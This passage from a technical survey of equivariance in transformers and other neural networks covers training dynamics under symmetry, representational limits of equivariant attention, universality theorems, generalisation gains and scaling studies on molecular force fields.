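Training can treat all bases alike and still produce a network that is not equivariant. Suppose we rotate all the inputs to a fully connected network by Q and adjust the initial weights of the first layer to match. Every step of gradient descent then rotates in the same way. If the initial weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the adjusted weights are just as likely as the original ones, so training on rotated data gives rotated networks with the same probabilities. Each individual network may still be far from equivariant. Similarly, gradient descent on (‖w‖² − 1)² from a rotationally symmetric random start in the plane is equally likely to end anywhere on the unit circle, but each run ends at a single point.

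If the initial weights are symmetric, however, the gradient of a symmetric loss is symmetric too, so gradient descent cannot leave the set of symmetric weights. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove a detailed result of this kind in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, for transformers trained on patterns in a prompt. One such task is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it. Relabelling the vocabulary does not change this rule, as long as the relabelling preserves any fixed associations between tokens that the task relies on.

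If the weights start in a certain small subspace, training keeps them there. A few elementary operations span this subspace, such as matching a token with itself, matching it with a fixed partner, or moving to the previous position. A handful of numbers, instead of millions, can then describe training.

Training that starts in a symmetric set can stay there even if the set does not attract nearby weights. For the loss (‖w‖² − 1)², gradient descent that starts at w = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero, but w = 0 has a higher loss than any point near it, so the smallest disturbance makes the vector move away. Musat and colleagues prove only that training cannot leave their subspace, and rely on experiments to argue that it attracts networks that start elsewhere. They also find that when several mechanisms inside the subspace can solve a task, the initial weights determine which one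 the network learns.

An algorithm with no preferred axes can also need more training data. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent coordinates of equal variance, and the target is the first coordinate. If a linear model starts at zero and learns by gradient descent from 100 examples, its final weight vector must be a linear combination of those 100 inputs. The same is true of every deterministic algorithm that learns a linear model and is equivariant to rotations and reflections, by the reflection argument that kept equivariant outputs in the span of the tokens. On average, the span of 100 random inputs captures a tenth of the squared length of the correct weight vector, which leaves 90% of the error. A method that checks which coordinate equals the target would need only one example.

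Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove a larger gap in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* On one classification task with inputs of dimension D, the number of examples needed grows as D² for any algorithm that treats all bases alike, but stays constant for a convolutional network, whose structure is tied to the axes.

Adam, the optimiser that most transformer training uses in some form, is equivariant to permutations of the axes but not to general rotations. It divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so permuting the entries of the gradient permutes the entries of the step in the same way. Rotation is different. If the first gradient is (3, 4) and the learning rate is 1, Adam's first step is (−1, −1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is (−1, 0), which is shorter and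 so cannot be a rotated version of the first step. This dependence on the choice of axes might contribute to the few very large coordinates that quantisation methods spread out by rotation.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Ông and Bökman all trained with Adam or a variant of it. In modular addition, the symmetry only permutes coordinates, so Adam respects it. In regression and on point clouds, the symmetry includes rotations, which Adam does not respect. The networks still learned QK matrices close to multiples of the identity in regression and nearly rotation-invariant attention weights on point clouds, so these patterns must come from the data and the loss. He and colleagues also report that their results hardly depended on the choice of optimiser, as one would expect when the best predictor is unique.

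## What equivariant attention can and cannot represent

No equivariant network of any size can compute a function that lacks the network's symmetry. An equivariant attention layer may also be unable to compute a function that has the symmetry but depends on three or more tokens jointly, because pairwise scores may not capture that dependence. More layers or another kind of attention may help in that case. Choosing one equivariant architecture with a fixed number of heads rules out further functions.

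### What the symmetry itself rules out

If a transformation g leaves an input X unchanged, equivariance gives f(X) = f(gX) = g f(X), so g leaves the output unchanged too. The output therefore has at least the symmetries of the input, however large the network is.

A permutation-equivariant transformer must give identical tokens identical outputs. For example, swapping the first two of the tokens (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves the input unchanged, so the first two outputs must be equal. Without position information or a mask, a transformer therefore cannot keep one copy of a repeated word and delete the other. A weaker limit applies to nearly identical tokens. If the outputs change at most L times as much as the inputs, the outputs for two tokens differ by at most L times the distance between the tokens.

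Equivariance to rotations and reflections also prevents a network from choosing between symmetric outcomes. For example, a straight horizontal rod compressed from both ends eventually buckles up or down. The reflection (a, b) → (a, −b) leaves the straight rod unchanged, so an equivariant network must predict no movement up or down, which is the average of the two possible outcomes but never happens. To predict one of them, the network needs another input that breaks the symmetry, such as a small random vector.

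An O(3)-equivariant layer also cannot compute the cross product. The cross product of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is (0, 0, 1). Reflection in the horizontal plane leaves both inputs unchanged but reverses (0, 0, 1), so the layer cannot return it. An SO(3)-equivariant layer can, but softmax attention with constant weight matrices cannot, because its equivariant weights also commute with reflections. The SE(3)-Transformer can compute the cross product because its value matrices depend on position.

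An O(3)-invariant network gives a molecule and its mirror image the same prediction. This is correct for their energy but wrong for the effect of a drug whose left- and right-handed forms act differently in the body. A network can tell the two forms apart with the triple product a·(b × c), which changes sign under reflection.

### Universal approximation and its price

A large enough transformer can approximate any continuous function that these exclusions don't rule out. A class of networks is universal for a set of continuous functions if, for every function in the set and every error ε > 0, some network in the class is within ε of the function on a bounded domain. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) surveys universality results for transformers.

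In an early result, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function that is zero outside a bounded region. Two heads of dimension 1 and four hidden neurons per block are enough if the number of blocks is unlimited. The theorem bounds an average error over all inputs, so the error may be large on a small set of them. With trained position vectors, the result extends to all continuous functions on a bounded domain.

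The proof has three stages:

1. Feed-forward layers round every coordinate to a grid with spacing δ.
2. Attention layers give each token a number that identifies both the token and the whole set it belongs to.
3. Feed-forward layers look up the right output for that number.

The second stage is the surprising one, because each layer compares tokens only in pairs. In an example with δ = ¼, the two tokens are 0.25 and 0.5. Each layer picks one grid value and raises any token with that value by 1/δ = 4 times the gap between the largest and smallest tokens. Two heads can compute the gap, one by attending to the largest token and the other by attending to the smallest. The first token rises by 4 × 0.25 = 1, to 1.25. The gap is now 0.75, so the second token rises by 4 × 0.75 = 3, to 3.5. The other pairs of distinct grid values end with a largest token of 3.25, 3.75, 6.5, 6.75 or 9.75, so a largest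 token of 3.5 identifies the pair. A last layer adds 64 times the largest token to both, giving 225.25 and 227.5.

The number of blocks required grows as n(1/δ)^(nd)/n! for n tokens with d coordinates. For ten tokens with three coordinates and δ = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10²⁴. Yun and colleagues point out that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case if we know only that the function is continuous.

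*Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (Siegel, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) considers smoother functions, for which |f(X) − f(Y)| is at most a constant times ‖X − Y‖^α, with α between 0 and 1. If such a function is permutation-equivariant, the number of parameters needed to approximate it with error ε grows as (1/ε)^(nd/2α), up to logarithmic factors. Deep Sets reaches this rate for invariant functions, and a two-block transformer reaches it for equivariant ones. The same rate is the best possible for ordinary networks with no symmetry built in.

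If the function is also invariant to rotations, reflections and translations, the exponent falls to (nd − 6)/2α in three dimensions, because these motions form a six-dimensional group. For ten points and α = 1, halving the error then requires 2¹² = 4,096 times as many parameters instead of 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Networks without built-in symmetry get the same saving, so Siegel and colleagues conclude that any advantage of building it in must come from optimisation or from needing less data, rather than from expressing invariant functions with fewer parameters.

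That conclusion holds only for growth rates, which ignore constant factors. For example, permutation symmetry does not change the exponent, but the count by Yun and colleagues contains a factor of 1/n!, which is about one in 3.6 million for ten tokens. Among rotation-invariant networks, the result covers only those that turn the points to standard orientations before applying Deep Sets. Siegel and colleagues give no rates for designs such as vector neurons.

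For rotation-equivariant outputs, Dym and Maron (2020), in *On the Universality of Rotation Equivariant Point Cloud Networks*, proved universality for networks that include the SE(3)-Transformer. They gave two sufficient conditions:

- The hidden features rotate with the points and are rich enough that linear maps of them give every translation-invariant, permutation-equivariant polynomial up to a chosen degree.
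- The final layer can use every rotation-equivariant linear map of the features.

For each equivariant polynomial, some linear map produces it from the features. Averaging that map over all rotations makes the map equivariant without changing the polynomial it produces. Since polynomials approximate continuous functions, universality follows.

However, the features become very large. A product of k three-dimensional vectors has 3ᵏ coordinates, or 59,049 for k = 10. Irreducible representations remove redundancy, but the proof still needs higher degrees for better approximations. According to *Complete Neural Networks for Complete Euclidean Graphs* (2023), other universality proofs for point clouds also relied on high-dimensional representations of rotations or permutations.

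These theorems have little bearing on a layer of fixed size, and they do not show what attention contributes. In the transformer that Siegel and colleagues construct, every token attends equally to all tokens, so attention only computes a sum, and very large feed-forward networks perform the rest of the computation. Dym and Maron likewise describe a universal network whose layers give all points equal weight. To find out what attention itself cannot represent, we have to fix its form and look for inputs it cannot distinguish.

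### Point sets that pairwise distances confuse

Some sets of points differ even though all their distances agree. The sets {0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17} and {0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17} on a line are an example. Each has 15 distances, and in both cases these are 1 to 13, 16 and 17. The sets are not mirror images of each other, so a network that pools all the distances into one list cannot distinguish two different shapes. Attention does not pool them, because each token has its own row of scores:

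| Token in first set | Its distances | Token in second set | Its distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 10, 12, 17 | 0 | 1, 8, 11, 13, 17 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 9, 11, 16 | 1 | 1, 7, 10, 12, 16 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 13 | 8 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 |
| 10 | 2, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 11 | 2, 3, 6, 10, 11 |
| 12 | 2, 5, 8, 11, 12 | 13 | 2, 4, 5, 12, 13 |
| 17 | 5, 7, 13, 16, 17 | 17 | 4, 6, 9, 16, 17 |

No list on the left appears on the right, so a single look at each token's distances separates the sets.

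In three dimensions, even these lists can agree. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022), in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, give two clouds of five points that share four points and differ in the fifth, which is (0, 1, 1) in one and (0, 1, −1) in the other. The squared distances are:

| Point | Cloud with (0, 1, 1) | Cloud with (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2, 6, 8, 14 | 2, 6, 8, 14 |
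| (−1, −1, 0) | 6, 6, 8, 14 | 6, 6, 8, 14 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 6, 6, 14, 32 | 6, 14, 14, 32 |
| (−2, 0, −2) | 6, 14, 14, 32 | 6, 6, 14, 32 |
| Fifth point | 2, 6, 6, 14 | 2, 6, 6, 14 |

Both clouds have the same five lists, although two of them belong to different points. A second layer distinguishes the clouds, because (1, 1, 0) is at squared distance 6 from (2, 0, 2) in both, and after one layer (2, 0, 2) has a different list in each.

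Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti used this pair to criticise an example from Villar and colleagues' paper that computes coefficients from a pooled list of the Gram matrix's entries. The two clouds have the same pooled entries, but the sums of the cubed eigenvalues of their Gram matrices differ by 192. The criticism does not apply to the general formula C(XXᵀ)X, because its coefficients can depend on each entry's position in the matrix.

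The distance version of the Weisfeiler–Lehman test relabels every point in rounds. Each new label records the point's old label and the label and distance of every other point. If this test cannot separate two point clouds, neither can any network that passes only scalars between points, with weights based on distances. This includes attention whose tokens hold only scalars and whose scores depend on distance.

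The main result of Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti is that the test fails for some clouds however many rounds it runs and however large each point's neighbourhood is. In a six-point case of their construction, the first cloud consists of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and their negatives. In the second, (0, 1, −1) and its negative replace (0, 1, 1) and its negative. In both clouds, the squared distances from each point to the other five are 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8, so all the labels are equal after the first round and stay equal in every later round. The test therefore cannot distinguish the clouds, although the second is a regular hexagon and the first is not flat.

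### Why vectors carry more than distances

An equivariant head that passes vectors can tell these two clouds apart. With M = R = I, the point (1, 1, 0) gives the other points the same weights in both clouds, since its row of inner products is the same. But its output is (0.70, 0.70, 0.34) in the first cloud and (0.70, 0.70, 0) in the hexagon. These outputs have lengths 1.05 and 0.99, so the next layer can use the difference.

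The squared length of a weighted sum of vectors contains the inner product of every pair of vectors in the sum. So when token i adds up vectors from tokens j and k, the length of the result depends on all three tokens. In the earlier example, token 1 gave the same weights to two different sets, but its outputs were (0.576, 0.424) and (0.576, 0). These have different lengths, so a second layer can distinguish the two sets.

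Vectors can sum to zero, which loses information about how the neighbours are arranged, as in the example of four neighbours in a square. Siegel and colleagues note that many popular rotation-equivariant networks may not be universal unless the inputs satisfy extra conditions.

The failure of distances affects real molecules. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti found pairs of arrangements of four water molecules that the test cannot separate. The energies in one pair are −0.92 and 2.43 eV, relative to four separate molecules. A distance-based network must predict the same energy for both, so its best prediction is their average, which is wrong by 1.68 eV for each arrangement. Over three such pairs, the root-mean-square error is at least 1.1 eV. That is about three quarters of the energy that holds the most stable arrangement together, which is 1.45 eV.

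When SchNet, a distance-based network, was trained on 17,000 clusters of two to four water molecules, its error on ordinary clusters kept falling with more data, but its error on the confusing pairs stayed above the limit. A simpler model that used angles between neighbours got below the limit, although it too was much less accurate on these pairs than on ordinary clusters. Smooth networks also have trouble near a confusing pair, because they must give similar outputs for similar arrangements.

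Any model that uses angles, which involve three points, can distinguish the known pairs of clouds that the simple distance test cannot. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti left open whether angles fail to distinguish other clouds. *Complete Neural Networks for Complete Euclidean Graphs* proved that its networks are complete, meaning they can distinguish any two different clouds. It also found that the distance test distinguishes almost all clouds.

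### Tasks that need three tokens at once

The same limit appears without any geometry. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines two tasks on N tokens, each of which is a whole number. Match2 asks, for each token, whether some token adds up with it to a multiple of K. Match3 asks whether some two tokens do. With K = 10, the token 3 has a match for Match2 if the set contains a 7, and for Match3 if it contains a 2 and a 5. Reordering the tokens reorders the answers in the same way, so both tasks are permutation equivariant.

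One head of dimension 3 solves Match2. It places each number at an angle θ on a circle and uses the score cos(θ_i + θ_j) = cos θ_i cos θ_j − sin θ_i sin θ_j, multiplied by a large constant. This pairwise score is highest exactly when the two numbers add up to a multiple of K. If there is no match, a blank token receives the attention.

For Match3, Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer needs H × m × p to be at least a constant times N/log log N, where H is the number of heads, m their dimension and p the number of bits per number. To see why, suppose two people, Alice and Bob, split the tokens other than the attending one. The softmax output is a ratio of two sums over tokens, so each person can summarise their share in about mp bits per head. If the attending token is 0, they must determine whether one of Alice's numbers and one of Bob's add up to a multiple of K, which in the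 worst case takes a number of bits proportional to N.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the limit remains even with infinitely many bits of precision. The number of heads, the embedding dimension or the size of the feed-forward network must grow as a power of N.

More layers help with Match3 if the data contain a hint about which tokens to combine. For example, if the second and third tokens must be neighbours in the sequence, one layer can add neighbouring tokens together and the next can solve Match2. Sanford and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that without such hints even deep transformers cannot solve Match3 efficiently. They also suspect that language tasks rarely require solving it. A model can link a subject, verb and object by first finding a pair and then adding the third word.

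A more direct remedy is to give attention weights to pairs of tokens (j, k) instead of single tokens. One such unit solves Match3, but it takes about n³ steps. Kozachinskiy and colleagues reduced the number of steps with Strassen attention, whose score for three tokens is the sum of three ordinary scores, one for each pair. *Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) reduces it further with tree attention, which keeps only the scores between i and j and between j and k. The exponential of their sum is a product, so the layer can sum over k for each j, then over j for each i. Each stage takes about n² steps.

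The following comparison concerns function composition. For example, the question "Sam lives in Toronto, Toronto is in Canada, so which country does Sam live in?" combines a function from people to cities with one from cities to countries.

| One unit of attention | Steps, up to small factors | Composes two functions | Composes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | n² | No | No |
| Third-order | n³ | Yes | No |
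| Strassen | n^2.37 | Yes | No |
| Tree | n² | Yes | Yes |

The exponent 2.37 assumes a matrix multiplication algorithm that nobody uses in practice. Two layers of ordinary attention can also compose two functions, so these designs mainly reduce the number of layers needed.

All four designs are permutation equivariant, but orthogonal equivariance is harder to achieve when attention scores triples of tokens. Negating every vector is an orthogonal transformation that changes the sign of a product of three vectors, so an invariant third-order score on vectors must be zero. The scores in Strassen and tree attention can be invariant because they are sums of inner products. The way these layers combine values would still have to change, since they multiply two tokens' values coordinate by coordinate, and the result depends on the choice of axes.

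### Repeated averaging makes tokens alike

Depth can also destroy information. If heads with M = aI and R = I are stacked without residual connections or feed-forward layers, each output is an average of the tokens with positive weights. If no token is longer than r, every weight is at least e^(−2|a|r²)/n. Each layer then multiplies the largest distance between tokens by at most 1 − e^(−2|a|r²), so all the tokens converge to a single point. In the three-token example with a = 1, the largest distance falls from 1.414 to 0.378 after one layer and 0.009 after two.

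With a residual connection followed by RMSNorm, whether the tokens converge can depend on where they start. Suppose R = bI with b > 0. Each new token is then a positive combination of the old ones, rescaled to a fixed length. If all tokens start strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, these combinations cannot cancel, and repeated mixing brings the tokens to one direction. If the tokens surround the origin, they need not converge. In the hexagon, each token's attention output is 0.70 times the token itself, so adding the residual and normalising leaves every token unchanged in every layer.

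Several things can prevent this collapse in trained transformers, including feed-forward layers and OV matrices that differ between heads. In the construction by Yun and colleagues, one head subtracts what another adds, which moves tokens apart.

### The error from imposing a wrong symmetry

None of these remedies helps if the task lacks the symmetry. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculated the smallest possible error in that case. They call equivariance correct where the true function has the model's symmetry and incorrect where it does not, as in the arithmetic task in which "+" and "−" trade places. They call it extrinsic where the symmetry turns real inputs into ones that never occur.

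An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the label with the highest total probability in that orbit. For example, if two inputs in one orbit have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, and all other orbits have consistent labels, the best classifier chooses the second input's label and is wrong 30% of the time. For an equivariant prediction of a vector, if the group acts by orthogonal matrices, the smallest possible mean squared error on an orbit is the variance of the targets after the transformation on each is undone.

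As an example, let the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) be equally likely, and let the task be to keep the first coordinate and set the second to zero. The targets are (1, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). Each input is (1, 0) rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, and undoing that rotation on the matching target gives (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), with mean (0.5, 0) and variance 0.25. The best equivariant function is therefore x/2, with a mean squared error of 0.25, while a linear map without the constraint can fit the targets exactly.

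Wang and colleagues tested the theory on printed digits with a network invariant to the rotations and reflections of a square. A 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down, so the network should get half of these two digits wrong, or 10% of all digits. It got 92.5% of all digits right, slightly more than the expected 90%, probably because the two digits differ in some fonts. An ordinary network got 96.6% right.

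Extrinsic equivariance doesn't force a sufficiently flexible network to make errors, but it can make a task harder to learn. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push one object left and another right. The two sides of its workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. A network with built-in mirror symmetry had to learn the shades to tell left from right, and it succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

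## What equivariance gains in generalisation

When a task has the symmetry, requiring equivariance excludes only wrong functions, so the model has less to learn from data. For some simple models, mathematicians have calculated exactly how much this improves generalisation. For transformers the evidence is experimental, and results are mixed on whether the advantage persists when data and compute are plentiful.

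### Averaging removes one part of the error

Take any predictor F and write F = F̄ + r, where F̄ is the equivariant group average defined earlier and r is a remainder that averages to zero. Suppose that the group acts on outputs by orthogonal matrices and that transforming an input does not change how likely it is. Then the expected inner product of r(X) with h(X) is zero for every equivariant function h:

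1. For any g, h(X)ᵀgF(g⁻¹X) = h(g⁻¹X)ᵀF(g⁻¹X), because g is orthogonal and h is equivariant.
2. Since g⁻¹X has the same distribution as X, the expected value of this product equals E[h(X)ᵀF(X)].
3. Averaging over g gives E[hᵀF̄] = E[hᵀF], so E[hᵀr] = 0.

If the true function T is equivariant, then so is F̄ − T, and expanding the square gives

E‖F − T‖² = E‖F̄ − T‖² + E‖r‖².

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, derive this identity, which implies that averaging strictly improves any predictor that is not already equivariant. For example, let the group swap two independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the target is T = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and training produces F = 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂. Then F̄ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ and r = 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂. The mean squared error of F is 0.10. Averaging removes the 0.08 due to r. The remaining 0.02 is due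 to the coefficients of F̄, which are equal but still too large.

The identity holds for any predictor, including a trained transformer, but it gives no estimate of r. It also requires the distribution of inputs to have the symmetry. If all the photographs in a dataset are upright, a classifier may be accurate on them and useless on rotated copies, and averaging its predictions over rotations can then make it less accurate on the upright photographs.

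### The exact gain in linear regression

Earlier theory mostly gave upper bounds on the error of symmetric models. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that, despite such bounds, ordinary training might learn the symmetry anyway, in which case imposing it would gain nothing. They therefore calculated the expected size of the non-symmetric part of the fitted model for linear regression.

The inputs have d independent normal coordinates of equal variance, and the output is θᵀx plus independent noise of variance σ². Least squares estimates θ from m examples. If θᵀx is invariant under the group and m is greater than d + 1, averaging the fitted predictor lowers its expected squared error by

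σ²q / (m − d − 1),

where q is the number of independent directions in weight space that averaging sends to zero. The total error above the noise level is σ²d/(m − d − 1), so averaging removes a fraction q/d of it. With several outputs, q is the number of entries in the weight matrix minus the dimension of the space of equivariant matrices. The table gives some values for d = 10, m = 31 and σ² = 1.

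| Symmetry | Outputs | Free weights without it | Free weights with it | Error above noise | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to changing one coordinate's sign | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Invariance to reordering the coordinates | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Equivariance to reordering the coordinates | 10 | 100 | 2 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

The two weights in the last row are the coefficients a and b in the Deep Sets form aI + b11ᵀ. The gain thus depends on how many free weights the symmetry removes, and a single reflection removes very few.

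Building the symmetry in before fitting helps more than averaging afterwards. For invariance to reordering, a model with one shared weight has an expected error of 0.034, compared with 0.05 for averaging. The difference is larger when examples are scarce. With five noise-free examples, inputs of variance 1 and θ of length 1, Elesedy and Zaidi's formula for m < d − 1 implies that averaging lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.29. With one shared weight, a single noise-free example is enough to determine θ exactly.

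### Sample gains for kernel regression

Kernel regression, which can fit nonlinear functions, predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training examples. Averaging the similarity over a group makes the prediction invariant. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves that, for a finite group G, this averaging has the same effect on the error bound as multiplying the number of training examples by a factor that approaches the group's size, |G|, as the training set grows. Under the paper's assumptions, no method can do better asymptotically. For reorderings of ten items, |G| is about 3.6 million, but the factor may be far smaller at realistic sample sizes.

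The same paper describes a related result for learning polynomials of degree ℓ in d variables. An ordinary kernel needs about d^ℓ examples, while an invariant kernel needs about d^(ℓ−α), where α measures how strongly the symmetry reduces the number of independent polynomials. If d = 100, ℓ = 3 and α = 1, the invariant kernel needs about 10,000 examples instead of a million.

*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) extends the theory to continuous groups. The main gain for these groups is a lower effective dimension, not a factor of |G|, since |G| is infinite. For instance, a function on a sphere that is invariant to rotation about the vertical axis depends only on height, so learning it is a one-dimensional problem instead of a two-dimensional one. Halving the squared error then takes about 2.8 times as many examples instead of 4, by the standard rate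 for functions of bounded slope.

All these theorems assume that the target has the symmetry exactly and that the learner fits either a linear function or a combination of fixed similarities. A transformer learns its own features, so none of the theorems applies to a trained one.

### Computation and approximate symmetry

Even when the examples determine a function, finding it may take too long. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) proves that knowing the symmetry does not generally remove this obstacle. For some classes of small equivariant networks, learning by methods such as gradient descent can still require computation that grows faster than any polynomial in the input size. The sample gains above therefore do not guarantee that training will succeed.

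Exact symmetry may also take more computation than its benefits justify. If we average F over k randomly chosen members of the group instead of all of them, the terms are independent and each has mean F̄, so on average a fraction 1/k of E‖r‖² remains. Averaging over 100 random reorderings of ten tokens therefore removes 99% of it on average, whereas the exact average needs all 3.6 million reorderings. The fraction does not depend on the size of the group, so the same calculation works for rotations. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) proves a general separation of this kind between approximate and exact symmetry, in an abstract model that measures difficulty by the amount of averaging. The theorem does not cover architectures that are equivariant by design and need no averaging.

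### Two transformers with the same compute

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on predicting the motion of colliding rigid objects. Each scene contained three to ten objects whose surfaces consisted of about 5,470 triangles on average, and each triangle was a token. Given the scene at two moments, the network had to predict the objects' positions at a third. The physics is equivariant to rotations, reflections and translations if the direction of gravity is an input that rotates with the scene.

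Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has all these symmetries. Both networks were permutation equivariant. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, and the data were practically unlimited. Each network's loss fell as C^(−γ), where C is the training compute. The exponent γ was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the Geometric Algebra Transformer, with overlapping confidence intervals. The Geometric Algebra Transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's throughout this range.

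With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. However, the training times of two models with the same nominal operation count could differ by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware poorly. Much of the equivariant model's advantage may therefore disappear in practice unless the implementation improves. If we extrapolate the two fitted curves, they meet near 10²⁷ operations, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether they meet at all.

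Brehmer and colleagues fixed training compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. Without augmentation, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one on small datasets. Augmentation, which randomly transforms the examples in every epoch (pass through the data), closed this gap when training lasted thousands of epochs. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model still did better.

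### Scaling exponents for force fields

A neural force field, or interatomic potential, predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained such models on 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. They could not train ordinary transformers stably at scale, so they compared message-passing networks, in which neighbouring atoms exchange information. Here the exponents did depend on the architecture:

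| Network | Treatment of rotation | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Loss remaining after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | no constraint | 0.142 | 0.31 | 72% |
| EGNN | scalars and vectors | 0.173 | 0.39 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 56% |
| eSEN | features of higher degree | 0.403 | 0.75 | 40% |

If these trends continue, the gap between plain message passing and eSEN will keep growing. The exponents also differed when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in GPU-hours, so the result does not depend on an idealised operation count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) reports a similar ranking for materials, with EquiformerV2 reaching a much lower loss than a plain transformer at every size tested.

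Augmentation did not change the plain network's compute exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 epochs, the plain network eventually overfitted without augmentation. Augmentation restored its exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead continued to grow. Adding a loss on five rotated copies of each molecule also left the exponent unchanged and multiplied the compute per molecule by six.

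It is less clear that the symmetry itself causes the better exponents. The last three networks all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Moving from plain message passing to EGNN adds the symmetry but raises the exponent by only 0.03. Most of the improvement comes with richer geometric features, such as angles among several atoms. The plain network also got worse with depth, whereas the others benefited from 12 to 16 layers.

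Kernel theory would not predict so large an effect either. The average molecule in this dataset had about 27 atoms and so 81 coordinates, and rotations remove only three of these. The data exponent should rise by about 4% according to the rate for functions of bounded slope, but it more than doubled between plain message passing and eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the dimension of the data.

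### Unconstrained models in practice

Some successful models have nevertheless dropped the equivariance constraint. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. AlphaFold 2 placed atoms using a form of attention that does not depend on the orientation of the whole protein. AlphaFold 3 replaced this module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The diffusion model was trained on randomly rotated structures. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture. The two systems also differ in their training objective and in the range of molecules they cover, so comparing their accuracy does not isolate the effect of symmetry.

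Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, tested a middle course called TransIP. A standard transformer computes an embedding of each molecule, and a small second network uses this embedding and a given rotation to predict the embedding of the rotated molecule. Training penalises the prediction error, which encourages embeddings that change in a regular way under rotation. Elhag and colleagues compared this method with augmentation using 4 million molecules. The table gives the average force error in meV/Å.

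| Parameters | Augmentation, 5 epochs | TransIP, 5 epochs | TransIP, 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180.3 | 146.6 | 31.9 |
| 85 million | 367.8 | 73.9 | 20.4 |
| 302 million | 485.2 | 57.8 | 14.7 |

The augmented models got worse as they grew, which suggests that their training had gone wrong and that they make a weak baseline. No augmented model was trained for 80 epochs. The 80-epoch TransIP models also received the distances between atoms as inputs, which are invariant by construction. Even so, the largest had more than twice the force error of a medium-sized eSEN, whose error was 6.8 meV/Å. The largest TransIP model was faster than a small eSEN, however, processing 25,000 atoms per second compared with 15,000.

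More data may reduce the value of built-in geometry. In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that is not rotation equivariant, with and without encodings of angles and distances. With 85 million parameters and 4 million molecules, the encodings lowered the force error from 7.55 to 6.88 meV/Å. With 102 million molecules, they lowered it only from 5.23 to 5.10, and the energy error was slightly lower without them. The version without encodings also ran 3.6 times as fast. In a 35-million-parameter model, though, the encodings reduced the force error by about 8% on both datasets, so more data alone did not make them unnecessary. This experiment bears on equivariance only indirectly, since neither version had the symmetry built in.

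Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) went further in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, giving an unmodified transformer only raw coordinates, atom types and global properties such as charge. With a billion parameters, the transformer was competitive on some measures with a network designed around physics and trained on the same data with the same compute.

### Where the remaining error lies

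The most recent comparison is *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026). It studies the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which applies attention to the links between an atom and its neighbours and learns rotational equivariance from augmented data.

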